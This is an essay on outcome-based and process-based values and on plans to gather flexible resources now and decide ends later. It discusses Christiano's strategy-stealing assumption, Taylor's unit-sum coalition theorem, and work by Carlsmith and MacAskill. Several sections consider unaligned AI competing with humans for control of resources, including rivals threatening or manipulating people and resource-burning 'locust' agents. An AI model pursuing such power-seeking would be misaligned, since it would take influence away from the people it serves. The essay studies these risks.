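# Outcome-based and process-based values, and the plan of deciding later

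## Two kinds of value and the plan of deciding later

People care about how things end up and also about how they come about, including who makes a decision, by what method, and at what point in their lives. Philosophers and economists treat these as different kinds of value. The difference matters for a type of plan that some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed, in which people first gather resources that would serve almost any purpose and choose the purposes later. The plan suits money well. How well it suits other things people value depends on what those values are about and on whether the things will still be available later.

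A couple has a baby, a two-year-old, a small shop and some savings. A trustee offers to take care of all of this for twenty years while they live comfortably elsewhere. The trustee will invest the savings, manage the shop, hire carers to bring up the children and make every other decision, down to the choice of school. At the end the couple will have the money, a thriving business, and two healthy, well-educated grown children who are fond of them. If the trustee makes no mistakes, so that the couple could not have done better themselves on any of these counts, what would they miss by accepting?

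People often delegate work such as managing their savings, even to agents who do not quite share their priorities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a paper on when to delegate decisions to AI, gives the examples of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay and a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. Both arrangements make sense because the agent's greater competence outweighs the difference in values. This is a comparison of results, and results are all that most people want from an investment account.

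Raising children is a different case. In *Family Values & Social Justice* (2007), the political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift consider something close to the trustee's offer, a state-run institution that raises children as well as families do without harming anyone else. They hold that adults would still lose by it, because parenting contributes to parents' well-being. A later chapter, *The Goods of Parenting* (2014), describes what the adults would lose. A parent has power over a child who cannot leave, must sometimes overrule the child for the child's own good, and shapes the values by which the child will later judge the parent. The parent also receives love that is spontaneous and unconditional, especially in the early years. In their view, friends, lovers and pets do not supply the same thing.

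The trustee's carers would have had some of this. Brighouse and Swift remark that nannies sometimes get nearly all of it, though the official parents can end the relationship at will. The couple would have had none, because after twenty years they could get to know the two children only as adults, when it would be too late to read them bedtime stories. A different couple might take the offer and miss nothing, since Brighouse and Swift also accept that some adults don't need to be parents and that parenting would make some people's lives worse.

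### The decide-later plan

The trustee's offer is an everyday example of a decide-later plan, which means gathering resources now that can serve many ends and choosing the ends later. An end is something a person wants for its own sake, while a means is something they want for what it brings. Money is an obvious example of a means, and it is useful to people who are unsure what they want because they can hold it before deciding which end it will serve.

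In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the wider class of such means "flexible influence", meaning power or resources whose holders can decide later what to do with them. The flexibility matters to him because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, and he relies on it to argue that humans could keep pace with AI systems that have other goals. In a comment under the essay, he writes that one natural strategy for an AI trying to get what its user wants is to reach a good position to influence the world "and then ask the user later."

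The plan of deciding later appeals most to someone who is unsure what she ultimately wants but expects it to still be available when she is ready, whatever it turns out to be. Her uncertainty is easy to accept, but her expectation is less so, since the couple's case suggests that it holds for only some goods.

### Outcome-based and process-based values

An outcome-based value ranks end states regardless of how or through whom people reached them, while a process-based value depends on how or by whom a result comes about. One can tell them apart by keeping the result the same, changing how people reached it or who did the work, and asking whether anything of value changed. If the couple care only about their account's balance, and not about who picked the shares that produced it, their interest in the account is outcome-based. If they feel a loss because strangers raised their two children,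 even though the children are just as happy and capable, part of what they valued was process-based.

*Introducing Procedural Utility*, by the economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer (2003), opens with a case that fits the test. Members of a university faculty are often unhappy about a decision when nobody has properly consulted them, even if they fully agree with it. Their complaint must therefore concern something other than the result. Frey and his colleagues say they lack procedural utility, the well-being people get from how a decision is made, apart from what the decision is. They trace it to psychological needs for autonomy, respect as a member of a group, and a sense of competence. Process-based value is broader, because it need not involve anyone's well-being. A citizen may think that a law ought to come from a vote and feel no happier when it does.

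Examples about fairness are clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice* discusses the coin toss that settles which team starts a game. Neither team has a claim to start, so there is no independent standard for a just result, and whatever justice the result has comes from the toss. The philosopher John Rawls called this pure procedural justice. If the referee skipped the toss and named the Blues, who would have won it anyway, the same team would start, but the Reds could still complain of unfairness. In Rawls's example of the cake, by contrast, requiring the person who cuts to take the last slice is a good rule because it leads to equal slices. Anyone who cares only about equal slices would be just as content with a machine that cut accurately.

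Suppose a mother has one sweet, which she cannot divide, and two children whom she loves equally. Giving it to either child has the same value to her, *v*. If she values only end states and averages them by their probability, a coin toss is worth ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*, so she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and handing the sweet to whichever child is nearer. Many parents would still insist on the toss, even if the children would never find out how the choice was made, because they value something that neither end state contains.

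Theories of justice divide along this line. The philosopher Robert Nozick calls a theory "end-state" if it defines justice by some overall property of a distribution, such as equality. His own theory is historical: people's holdings are just if they acquired them by legitimate steps, such as gift or contract, from others who were entitled to them. If two countries have identical distributions of wealth, but one arrived at its distribution by trade and the other by theft, an end-state theorist has to call them equally just, whereas Nozick would call the second unjust.

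The test needs careful handling because people value many processes for the results they usually bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers judge a procedure largely by the justice of the outcomes it tends to produce, and that they defend fair trials chiefly because such trials mostly convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Someone who prefers a trial to a guess for that reason alone holds an outcome-based value. To find out whether the trial has any further worth, one has to imagine the same verdict, with the same accuracy and the same effects on everyone afterwards, and ask whether it matters that the accused had a chance to speak. The couple's trustee had to be flawless for the same reason. If the carers had raised colder or less happy children, the result would have been worse, and the case would have revealed little about process.

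One could object that the process is itself something that happens, and so is part of the outcome. Frey and colleagues accept this usage if "outcome" covers everything people value. But they argue that economists in practice use the word for instrumental results, often sums of money, and that this narrower usage omits some of what people value. The test also uses the narrower sense. It holds fixed what the economist Amartya Sen calls the culmination outcome, which is the result described without the process that led to it, and leaves open whether a fuller description should include the process.

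Process-based values are different from "process-based supervision", a method of training AI by judging the steps of its work instead of the final result. The research organisation Ought has advocated this method.

### Values that refer to their holder

The couple felt a loss partly because they wanted to bring up the children themselves, and the trustee had arranged only for some loving adult to do it. Philosophers call this kind of value or reason agent-relative, meaning that it refers to the person who holds it.

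The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* uses a phone call to explain the difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Suppose I have a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. The reason is agent-neutral if the underlying principle is that anyone has reason to do what will make someone happy, since I would then have as much reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. It is agent-relative if the principle is that a person has reason to do what will make their own friend happy, because nobody can state that reason in full without referring back to the person who has it. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives further examples of agent-relative reasons for doing something, such as that I promised to do it, that it is in my interest, or that it is to the advantage of my children.

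Agent-relative values are often process-based, but a value can be either one without the other. An egoist who wants to be rich, and does not mind how, has an agent-relative value that is wholly outcome-based. Someone who wants hospitals everywhere to allocate scarce organs by a fair draw, whoever the patients are, has a process-based value that is agent-neutral. The holder's role in the value is what matters for delegation. The egoist only has to receive the wealth, so a good trustee can satisfy him completely. A parent who wants to look after her own child has to do it herself, so no trustee, however able, can do that for her.

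### Storable and time-bound goods

Whether a good can be postponed is a separate question from whether its value lies in the result or in the process. A good is storable if its holder can save resources now and have it later, with no loss by the holder's own standards. A good is time-bound if people can have it only at a certain date, at a certain stage of life, or while a matter is still undecided. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

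| | Storable | Time-bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome-based** | A sum of wealth | A ripe fruit, or a pleasant afternoon |
| **Process-based** | A fair lottery that people can hold in any year | A parent's own care for a small child |

Wealth is the easy case for the plan of deciding later, and probably the reason the plan looks so natural. An owner who leaves money alone for ten years normally still has it, often with interest.

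The value of the peach on the kitchen table is purely outcome-based, since its eater does not care who picked it or how it reached the shop. The peach will still be inedible in a fortnight, but whether its value can be stored depends on what the person wants. Someone who would like a good peach at some point can set aside the price of one and buy it next summer. Someone who wants this afternoon to be pleasant, with these friends in town and the weather fine, cannot save up for it. The phrase "by the holder's own standards" is therefore important, because the value of the same peach can be storable for one person and not for another.

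Lotteries show that a process can be postponed without losing its value. If two towns have equal claims to a painting, drawing lots in ten years would be as fair as drawing them this year. The towns may regret the years without the painting, but that is a complaint about the outcome. Sometimes, however, the process cannot be postponed. *From Choice to Chance?*, a philosophical paper on rescue and fairness, describes two castaways and a lifeboat that can reach only one of them in time. Many writers in ethics, welfare economics and political science hold that the rescuer must give each castaway an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin. The same value is at stake as in the towns' draw, but the rescuer cannot put off the coin toss until next year because both castaways would be dead by then.

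Brighouse and Swift list the ways in which parents pass advantages to their children, from gifts and bequests to bedtime stories. They ask which of these a just state should protect, and answer that bedtime stories qualify because the relationship between parent and child depends on such intimacy, whereas bequests do not qualify on that ground. Money for a bequest can also stay in a bank for forty years, while a bedtime story requires a child of the right age and a parent in the room. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, an article on religious upbringing, remarks that the goods of family relationships are not goods "like cars or washing machines". One consequence is that a parent cannot buy them later, however rich he or she is.

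The decide-later plan loses a good when that good is time-bound, whether it is outcome-based or process-based. Arguments about the plan easily go wrong if they use only one of these two distinctions. Even if all human values were outcome-based, a defender would still have to account for the peach, which is time-bound. A critic who showed that people care deeply about fair procedures would have to explain why people could not hold those procedures later. Sorting all goods by whether they are time-bound would take more than four examples.

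Process-based values add a difficulty of their own because they can apply to gathering resources as well as to using them later. Christiano acknowledges that people sometimes have preferences about how they acquire resources in the short term. A person who cares whether her fortune came from honest trade has to act on that value while she is making the money.

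## The case for gathering resources first

A simple example shows the appeal of waiting. Suppose a woman has 100 units of some resource and two possible goals, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the right one for her. A unit spent on the right goal yields one unit of value, and a unit spent on the wrong goal yields nothing. If she spends everything today on a guess, her expected value is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Splitting the resource equally also yields 50, because half goes to the wrong goal. If she instead invests the 100 units until they double, and by then knows which goal is right, she can spend all 200 on it and get 200 units of value.

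Waiting has made her four times better off. Without any growth, she would have had 100 by waiting instead of 50 by guessing, or twice as much. That difference of 50 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until she knows more. The other factor of two is ordinary investment growth, which would have been a reason to save even if she had known her goal from the start.

More generally, let *p* be her chance of picking the right end today, *q* her chance of picking it later, and *g* the factor by which her resources grow while she waits. Waiting is better whenever *q* × *g* is greater than *p*. The less she knows now, the better waiting looks. With ten equally likely ends, a guess today is worth 10 units and waiting is still worth 200. This assumes that either end will take the same resources to achieve later as it does today, which is true of only some goods.

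The sum also leaves out everyone else. While she waits, rivals who already know what they want may get ahead of her and take what she planned to buy. Christiano tries to address that worry in his essay.

### Keeping pace with a rival that knows what it wants

Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI (AI with goals that people do not share) controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. If the unaligned AI wants only paperclips, it can start planning for them at once, whereas an AI working for people has to cope with their not having decided what they want. This apparent advantage casts doubt on the hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving things people like. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes the problem this way in a comment under the essay, and adds that solving it might seem to require aligned AI that is better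 than its unaligned rivals.

Christiano argues that the advantage is smaller than it looks. In his view, the long-run future depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. Apart from avoiding extinction, people can do little to change which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but he thinks the amount is small, since present decisions shift the date by decades and astronomical events take millions of millennia. Present decisions therefore matter mainly by giving some preferences more influence than others.

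Much of that influence comes from controlling resources, and most ways of gaining resources work for anybody. If an unaligned AI has a good plan for making money, an aligned AI can follow the same plan and pay the proceeds into a different account. Christiano generalises this into the assumption that, for any way an unaligned AI could gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous way to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory that the second player in certain symmetrical games has no guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Christiano expects an aligned AI to use whatever procedure its rival would have used to find a good plan, rather than watch the rival and copy each move.

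The word "flexible" makes this an argument for deciding later. If the assumption is true, people who are still unsure of their long-run ends can compete now and choose when they are ready, rather than having to choose in ignorance or fall behind.

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. Some people gain influence by working with others who share their values, and a group can copy that only if its own values are at least as common, so a minority cannot copy a majority. A parliament with obscure rules might allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and have no equivalent for any other. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers the first, a failure to align AI at all, the most important. The last is that people care about things other than the long-run future.

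Two of the eleven are a particular problem for people who have not decided what they want. If an AI's instructions are to "do whatever these people turn out to want", those people have to stay alive and keep their judgement until they can say. A rival could threaten them with an engineered plague or try to manipulate them. An AI built to make paperclips has no comparable weakness, because it does not need to consult anyone. Christiano thinks people could protect themselves, in the extreme case by putting some humans into cold storage, but he recognises that most people would hate to live in a world where that was necessary. He ends by treating the assumption as a good enough approximation to reason from, while looking for cases where it fails.

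### Jessica Taylor's symmetry argument

The step from 99% of resources today to 99% of the future comes from *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a total of 1 among the players, with no negative shares. The division may also depend on a fact that no player knows. The game is symmetric if players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

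Taylor proves that in such games, a coalition that knows the other players' policies can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation if it contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

For the proof, suppose *k* = 100, with one AI and 99 humans. Each human copies the AI's method of choosing an action, making any random choices independently. All 100 players are now in the same position, so each has the same expected share, *s*. The shares add up to 1, so 100*s* = 1 and *s* = 0.01. The humans' combined expected share is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99. If the AI controls a block of several players, the humans divide into 99 blocks of that size and each copies the AI's block.

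The humans do not need to know the hidden fact or to coordinate across blocks. Taylor stresses the point about coordination because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it hard for 99% of the world to share a secret plan.

Taylor's assumptions are strong, however. The theorem assumes a fixed total, so it does not apply to a war that destroys half of what the two sides are fighting over. It also assumes that the players are interchangeable, but in real life the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, and a mine owner's strategy is of little use to someone who owns a port. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources, but she admits it is not obvious how to extract such a method from a rival's behaviour and apply it elsewhere. The guarantee also cannot be made stronger, because,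 as a commenter points out, in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

Christiano hoped only for a proportional share, so the theorem is strong enough for his purpose wherever its assumptions hold. But its shares are amounts of a resource, and Taylor proves nothing about what the winners will be able to do with them.

### Having influence and getting a good result

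Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI alignment debates, raises this gap in the comments under Christiano's essay. He thinks people, sometimes including himself, use the phrase "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim is that humans can capture about as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of similar size. The stronger claim adds that, given the nature of the universe and human values, capturing this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. Christiano had explained that he wanted the assumption in order to argue that a given AI "would result in an OK outcome". That argument needs the stronger claim, but his essay defines only the narrow one. The example of the couple with the trustee shows how the narrow claim could hold without the stronger one, since no amount of evidence about their investments would settle whether they had done well.

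Wei Dai suggests some ways in which influence might fail to bring a good result. One is that certain momentous decisions may have to be made before people have done much thinking, whatever the date. If so, people could not safely do a lot of thinking in a race for resources and leave those decisions for later. The examples he has in mind come from speculative work on bargaining with other civilisations, in which learning too much before making a commitment can be a disadvantage. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replies that only relevant thinking should count. People would learn nothing about bargaining from designing a better cooling system for computers, for instance, so they could do that and still put off the decision.

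In another of Wei Dai's examples, an unaligned AI might use up things that are valuable for human purposes to obtain things that are valuable for its own. If people's AI copied this strategy, they could discover what they wanted only after using up what they needed to get it. Wei Dai immediately sets this objection aside because Christiano had proposed his approach as an interim measure, to last perhaps a thousand years at most, before anyone has used most of the universe's resources. This reply is fair for energy and raw materials, since there is vastly more of both beyond the solar system. It is less comforting if the AI's factories have replaced an old forest that people later realise they cared about, because resources from elsewhere could not replace it.

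### Letting an AI gather while the ends wait

The plan also depends on a division of labour, since somebody has to gather the resources while the people who will use them are still thinking. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains how this might work by separating labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In his example, a family hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard does the work, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Often one person fills all three roles, as when someone works to support himself.

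Carlsmith uses the separation to argue that human values need not lose out even if AI does almost every job more efficiently than biological humans can, as he is confident it will in the long run. People could supply the values and leave the labour to machines. He imagines everyone having a highly competitive AI assistant that earns money, protects its owner and even fights wars, then returns with the resources it has won. The owner then decides how to use them. She need not decide beforehand, because an assistant can gather money and computing power without being told what they are for.

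He is uneasy about this picture. Right after describing it, he calls it "kind of alien" and says it rests on assumptions one could question, though he thinks there is something in it worth pursuing. He returns to this doubt in his last answer to the audience, where he suspects that the whole discussion is not quite right to treat what an agent wants and its ability to get it as separable. But he thinks a critic who denies that they are separable also owes an alternative account that works.

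Parents who hire a security guard do not much mind who does the guarding, so this case favours the separation. Bedtime is a harder case because the work of putting a child to bed is part of what the parents value.

Carlsmith's main concern in the talk is that good values might lose even if the separation works perfectly. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. An AI that wants paperclips would not do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and a person saving for a purpose she hasn't chosen yet would destroy her savings by doing it. How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel and war. One commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, and so estimates that ignoring locusts altogether would lose around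 20% of the future's value.

Locusts are an extreme hypothetical, and Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the rival after seeing the plan. He also has the more ordinary worries that agents who refuse to lie or steal may lose to agents who are willing to, and that agents who stop to reflect may lose to those who press on, even when pressing on is a mistake by their own standards. The second worry is awkward for a plan meant to give people time to reflect.

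Carlsmith remarks that the strategy-stealing assumption unsurprisingly came from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results. The assumption is most plausible for people with outcome-based values, because two rivals who care only about end states can behave identically until the last step, when one makes paperclips and the other makes people happy. Someone who cares how she gets her resources, or who will be making decisions along the way, may have to act differently from her rival much sooner.

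### Means that suit some ends better than others

The option-value sum treated each unit as equally useful for either end. Rawls needed something similar for his theory of justice, to compare people's shares without judging their plans of life. He used what he called primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth as examples. Rawls was comparing people with different plans, but someone who is undecided faces much the same problem with her own possible futures, because she wants means that will serve her whichever plan she adopts.

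Critics of Rawls have objected that primary goods suit some plans better than others. Wealth and a free choice of occupation help a man who wants to start a company much more than they help a woman who wants to live in a close religious community where everyone shares the work and owns very little. She most needs other people who want to live that way too. Giving both of them equal bundles of primary goods would therefore not be neutral between their plans. Similarly, a person who spends twenty years accumulating money to keep her options open will be much better prepared to start the company than to join the community.

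Taylor considers a version of this difficulty in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. A convergent instrumental subgoal is one that is useful for almost any final goal, and the usual example is acquiring money. Taylor observes that such subgoals converge only partly, because some kinds of power are more useful for some values than for others. She imagines that in ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, and that people disagree irreconcilably about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue. There is then no single answer to how much power anyone has, because it depends on the colour of the sun.

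An AI buying panels for an undecided owner can protect her position by matching the market. Suppose other people own 54 green-absorbing panels and 36 blue-absorbing ones, and the owner can afford 10. The AI buys 6 green and 4 blue. She then owns 6 of the 60 green panels and 4 of the 40 blue ones, so she gets 10% of the energy whichever type turns out to work. Buying only green would have given her 10 of the 64 green panels, and so about 16% of the energy if green turned out to work, but none if blue did. Taylor accepts that the mixed purchase is worse than acting on a firm belief, but the owner keeps her relative power.

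She thinks the method extends from beliefs to some values, such as how much people care about the near future compared with the distant future, or which parts of the universe they most want to settle. An AI would estimate what kinds of power its competitors are acquiring and acquire them in the same proportions.

This partly answers the critics of primary goods, because an undecided person can hold a mixture of resources instead of relying on a single all-purpose one. But the mixture is the one her competitors have chosen, so it protects her only against falling behind them in the things they want. If none of them is acquiring what a religious community needs, she will have none of it if she later decides she wants that life.

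### Viatopia

MacAskill's own proposal goes further than collecting useful means. He calls it viatopia, from the Latin for "by way of" and the Greek for "place". He means by it a stage that a society passes through, from which it is on course to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would contain. In *Better Futures* (2025), an earlier series of essays, he and Fin Moorhouse count a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill thinks nobody today can confidently describe such a future. Past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations, and he expects ours would too.

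People can often recognise a good waystation without knowing their destination. MacAskill's examples are a teenager who has no career in mind but knows an education will keep options open, and lost travellers who climb to higher ground to survey the terrain. For a whole society, he suggests "societal primary goods" that would help whatever its members were aiming for. These include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war.

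A society could have all of these and still choose badly, so MacAskill adds conditions that concern the choice itself. People should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, public deliberation should favour better arguments over time, and the arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These conditions distinguish viatopia from hoarding, which does nothing to improve a society's judgement. Viatopia might take the form of the "long reflection", an idea MacAskill earlier promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a flourishing society would be.

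Keeping society's options open sometimes means not gathering resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill recommends delaying large-scale claims on resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance. Seizing the energy first and deciding later what to do with it would be an excellent way for that group to keep its own options open, but everyone else would lose most of their say. Christiano's argument is about how one group can avoid losing influence to another, so it gives each group a reason to keep up in such a race, whereas MacAskill would prefer that the race not start.

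In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill proposes a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. He accepts that the ban would itself be a large decision, but calls it "lock-out" because it is meant to stop anyone from deciding the larger question prematurely. *Better Futures* also gives the example of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, whose founding countries signed only interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and those came into force after another four. MacAskill notes that the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

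The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asks whether viatopia is vacuous, since it seems to mean only getting to a place from which we can get somewhere good. MacAskill concedes that it is a framework for organising thought and not a very substantive claim, but argues that it still changes what people would do. A utopian who was sure of a moral theory might build it into a powerful AI and hand over control. Someone who preferred fixing visible problems one at a time might rush to develop AI because it could cure diseases. A person aiming for viatopia would reject the handover and might accept slower cures to lower the risk of getting stuck with a bad future.

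That is a real difference, although much depends on questions he leaves open, including who should hold power and when the major decisions should happen. He firmly favours distributing power widely, but he is less settled on timing and acknowledges arguments for making some very large decisions early. In a *Better Futures* footnote, he also explicitly sets aside the question of whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process as well as turn out well.

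## The view that a process can count as part of an outcome

One reply to the couple's complaint is that it was about an outcome all along. If they mind that strangers brought up their children, they can rank that future below the one in which they did the work themselves. The description of an outcome can cover anything a person cares about, including who did what and when. Someone who treated all her values like this would have a single ranking of outcomes, and it might seem that she only needed enough resources to reach the top of it. The decide-later plan would then suit her as well as it suits an investor.

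### Sen's two descriptions of a result

Sen gave economists a precise version of the first half of this reply. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) points out that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In his best-known example, a guest at a garden party sees which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host steered her into it, but if she chooses for herself, she takes a less comfortable one because she doesn't want to be the person who grabbed the best seat.

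The culmination outcome would be the same whether the host put her in the comfortable chair or she rushed over to it, since she would end up sitting there either way. The comprehensive outcomes would differ because they include the process. She would very much like the host to put her in the chair, but she wants to avoid rushing over to it.

The distinction can matter for much more than manners. In *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2021) recalls Sen's comparison of two people who are equally undernourished, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food. Sen's capability approach treats the two cases differently because it judges how well off people are partly by the lives they could have chosen. The economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote in 2000 that Sen was still judging by consequences, and later wrote that he was not. Qizilbash shows that whether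 Sen was doing so depends on which kind of outcome is meant. The meal the fasting woman could have eaten can be part of her comprehensive outcome but not her culmination outcome.

### How inconsistent choices become consistent

Economists often use the weak axiom of revealed preference to check whether someone's choices are consistent. If a person picks *x* when she could have had *y*, she should not pick *y* on another occasion when she could have had *x*. Polite people often break this rule. Another of Sen's examples is a person who prefers mangoes to apples but will not take the last mango from the basket, though she would be pleased if someone insisted that she have it.

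Suppose the basket holds one mango and one apple, and she takes the apple. On another day it holds two mangoes and one apple, and she takes a mango. Judged by the fruit alone, she has contradicted herself, because she could have had either kind both times. But her choices fit the following ranking of fuller outcomes, with the best at the top:

1. She eats the last mango because her host insists.
2. She takes a mango and leaves another in the basket.
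3. She takes an apple.
4. She takes the last mango herself.

From the first basket she could get only the third or fourth of these, and from the second only the second or third. Each time she took the higher one.

This method can be taken too far. A man who picks tea over coffee at three o'clock and coffee over tea two minutes later could claim to prefer tea at three and coffee at two minutes past. If every difference in circumstances made a different outcome, nobody could be inconsistent, and we couldn't use the ranking to predict what anyone will do next. The description of an outcome should therefore include only differences that someone could have a reason to care about, such as whether a mango is left for the other guests.

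Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) builds on Sen's paper and generalises it. Sandbu extends the formal theory of preference to cover processes as well as final outcomes, and proves that the weak axiom still holds if preferences meet certain separability conditions. Preferences are separable, roughly, when a person's ranking of one thing does not depend on another. A lecturer may want her department to consult her about a new appointment, but still rank the candidates in the same order whether or not it does. The garden-party guest's preferences are not separable, because she ranks the comfortable chair first if the host chooses but not if she chooses herself.

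Separability also matters for delegation. If the lecturer's preferences are separable, an agent who knows how she ranks the candidates can at least appoint the right one, even if she is annoyed that nobody asked her. If preferences are not separable, the agent may get the result itself wrong. A man might treasure a scarf with crooked stripes because his daughter knitted it, but want straight stripes on any scarf from a shop. An assistant who noticed that he liked the crooked stripes and ordered him more such scarves from a factory would have misunderstood what he wanted.

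Frey and colleagues defend procedural utility as a separate category, which even economists who accept that people value processes may think unnecessary. They compare it with "transaction costs", the costs of making a deal, such as finding a partner and agreeing on a contract. Naming these costs helped economists explain things they had been overlooking, although one could say that economics had always covered them as ordinary costs. Procedural utility should likewise help economists study institutions. People may accept an unfavourable result from a good procedure, as litigants often do, and get little satisfaction from a favourable result that a bad procedure produced.

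This argument defends the label as useful, but it does not show that processes could never appear in a list of outcomes. The label is useful to planners for the same reason, since someone listing outcomes is likely to include the money but forget the meeting where people had their say.

### Turning duties into rankings

Philosophers have taken this idea much further by "consequentializing" moral theories. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism counts the same acts as right. James Dreier describes the basic method as taking whatever features of an act matter in the rival theory and building them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the new ranking counts a broken promise as a bad consequence.

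A process can count as part of an outcome only if an act's outcome includes the act itself as well as its effects. Even then, counting broken promises as bad is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so Abe should break his if outcomes are ranked simply by the number of broken promises. Most people think he should keep it.

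The usual solution is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is ranking them. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which the other two keep theirs, while a bystander may rank them the opposite way. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by S. A. Schroeder, describes the general idea as letting value be relative to agents and times. For instance, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

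Values that depend on personal ties can be rewritten in the same way. Dreier finds it quite plausible that I should prefer my children's safety to your children's, and that you should prefer the reverse. The couple can likewise rank "we bring up our children" above "equally good carers bring up our children" without expecting the carers to agree.

Some philosophers do this for a practical reason. Seth Lazar rewrites a theory of duties as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory to work out what the duties require when people are unsure of the facts. The case for deciding later relies on calculations of that kind, and they cannot take account of the couple's wish to raise their own children until someone includes it in the ranking.

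Critics object that the rewritten theories get the order of explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross both argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. A mother might similarly say that she reads to her daughter because she loves her, and that she has never tried to bring about a world in which she does more reading. Defenders reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. The decide-later plan does not need to settle this dispute about why an act is right. It has to allow for the mother's wish to read to her daughter, whatever her reason for it.

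### What cannot be rewritten

In *Consequentialize This* (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown tests the limits of the method. He sets aside the dispute about explanation and lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise. He proves that, even on these generous terms, a moral theory can be rewritten as a single complete ranking of possible worlds only if it meets three conditions.

His condition of "agent neutrality" requires that everyone have the same permissible choices when given the same set of possible worlds. Theories that forbid each person to violate rights, even to prevent more violations by others, fail this condition. Suppose you and I each have to choose between a world where only you violate a right and a world where only I do. Under such a theory, I must choose the first world and you must choose the second, so no single ranking of the worlds can fit both requirements.

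The "no moral dilemmas" condition requires that every situation contain at least one permissible act. A theory with several absolute prohibitions may break it, because someone might be unable to obey one prohibition without violating another. In reply, some philosophers have suggested a circular ranking, in which *A* is better than *B*, *B* is better than *C* and *C* is better than *A*, so that every option is worse than some other. That would reproduce the dilemma, but a circular ranking has no best option for a person to spend years saving towards.

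Under the condition Brown calls "dominance", if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, then *y* must not be right in any other situation where *x* is available. Theories that require only a good enough result can break this rule. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is replaced with one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the one worth 100 is still available.

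The obvious answer to the problem of agent neutrality is that each person should maximise what is good relative to her. Brown compares this to a race in which both runners aim to win, though a different event would fulfil that aim for each of them. He objects that such a theory doesn't settle how an outcome for me compares with an outcome for you, so if one combined ranking fits the theory, others fit it equally well. There is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise.

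This limit hardly affects a woman planning her own life, because she needs only her own ranking. It matters more for proposals that humanity should gather resources and then choose the best future. If each person's values refer to that person, humanity may have no single ranking to use, however long it waits.

Brown also mentions a way around agent neutrality that he does not pursue. His proof assumes that anyone could face a choice among any set of worlds, which he admits is unrealistic, since nobody could choose never to have existed. If people can choose only among worlds that are open to them, the worlds I could choose may not overlap with those you could choose, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out. This might happen with Sen's comprehensive outcomes, since you cannot bring about an outcome in which I was the one who chose. But the detail that makes the rewriting easier also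 restricts who can bring about the outcome and, if the description includes a date, when.

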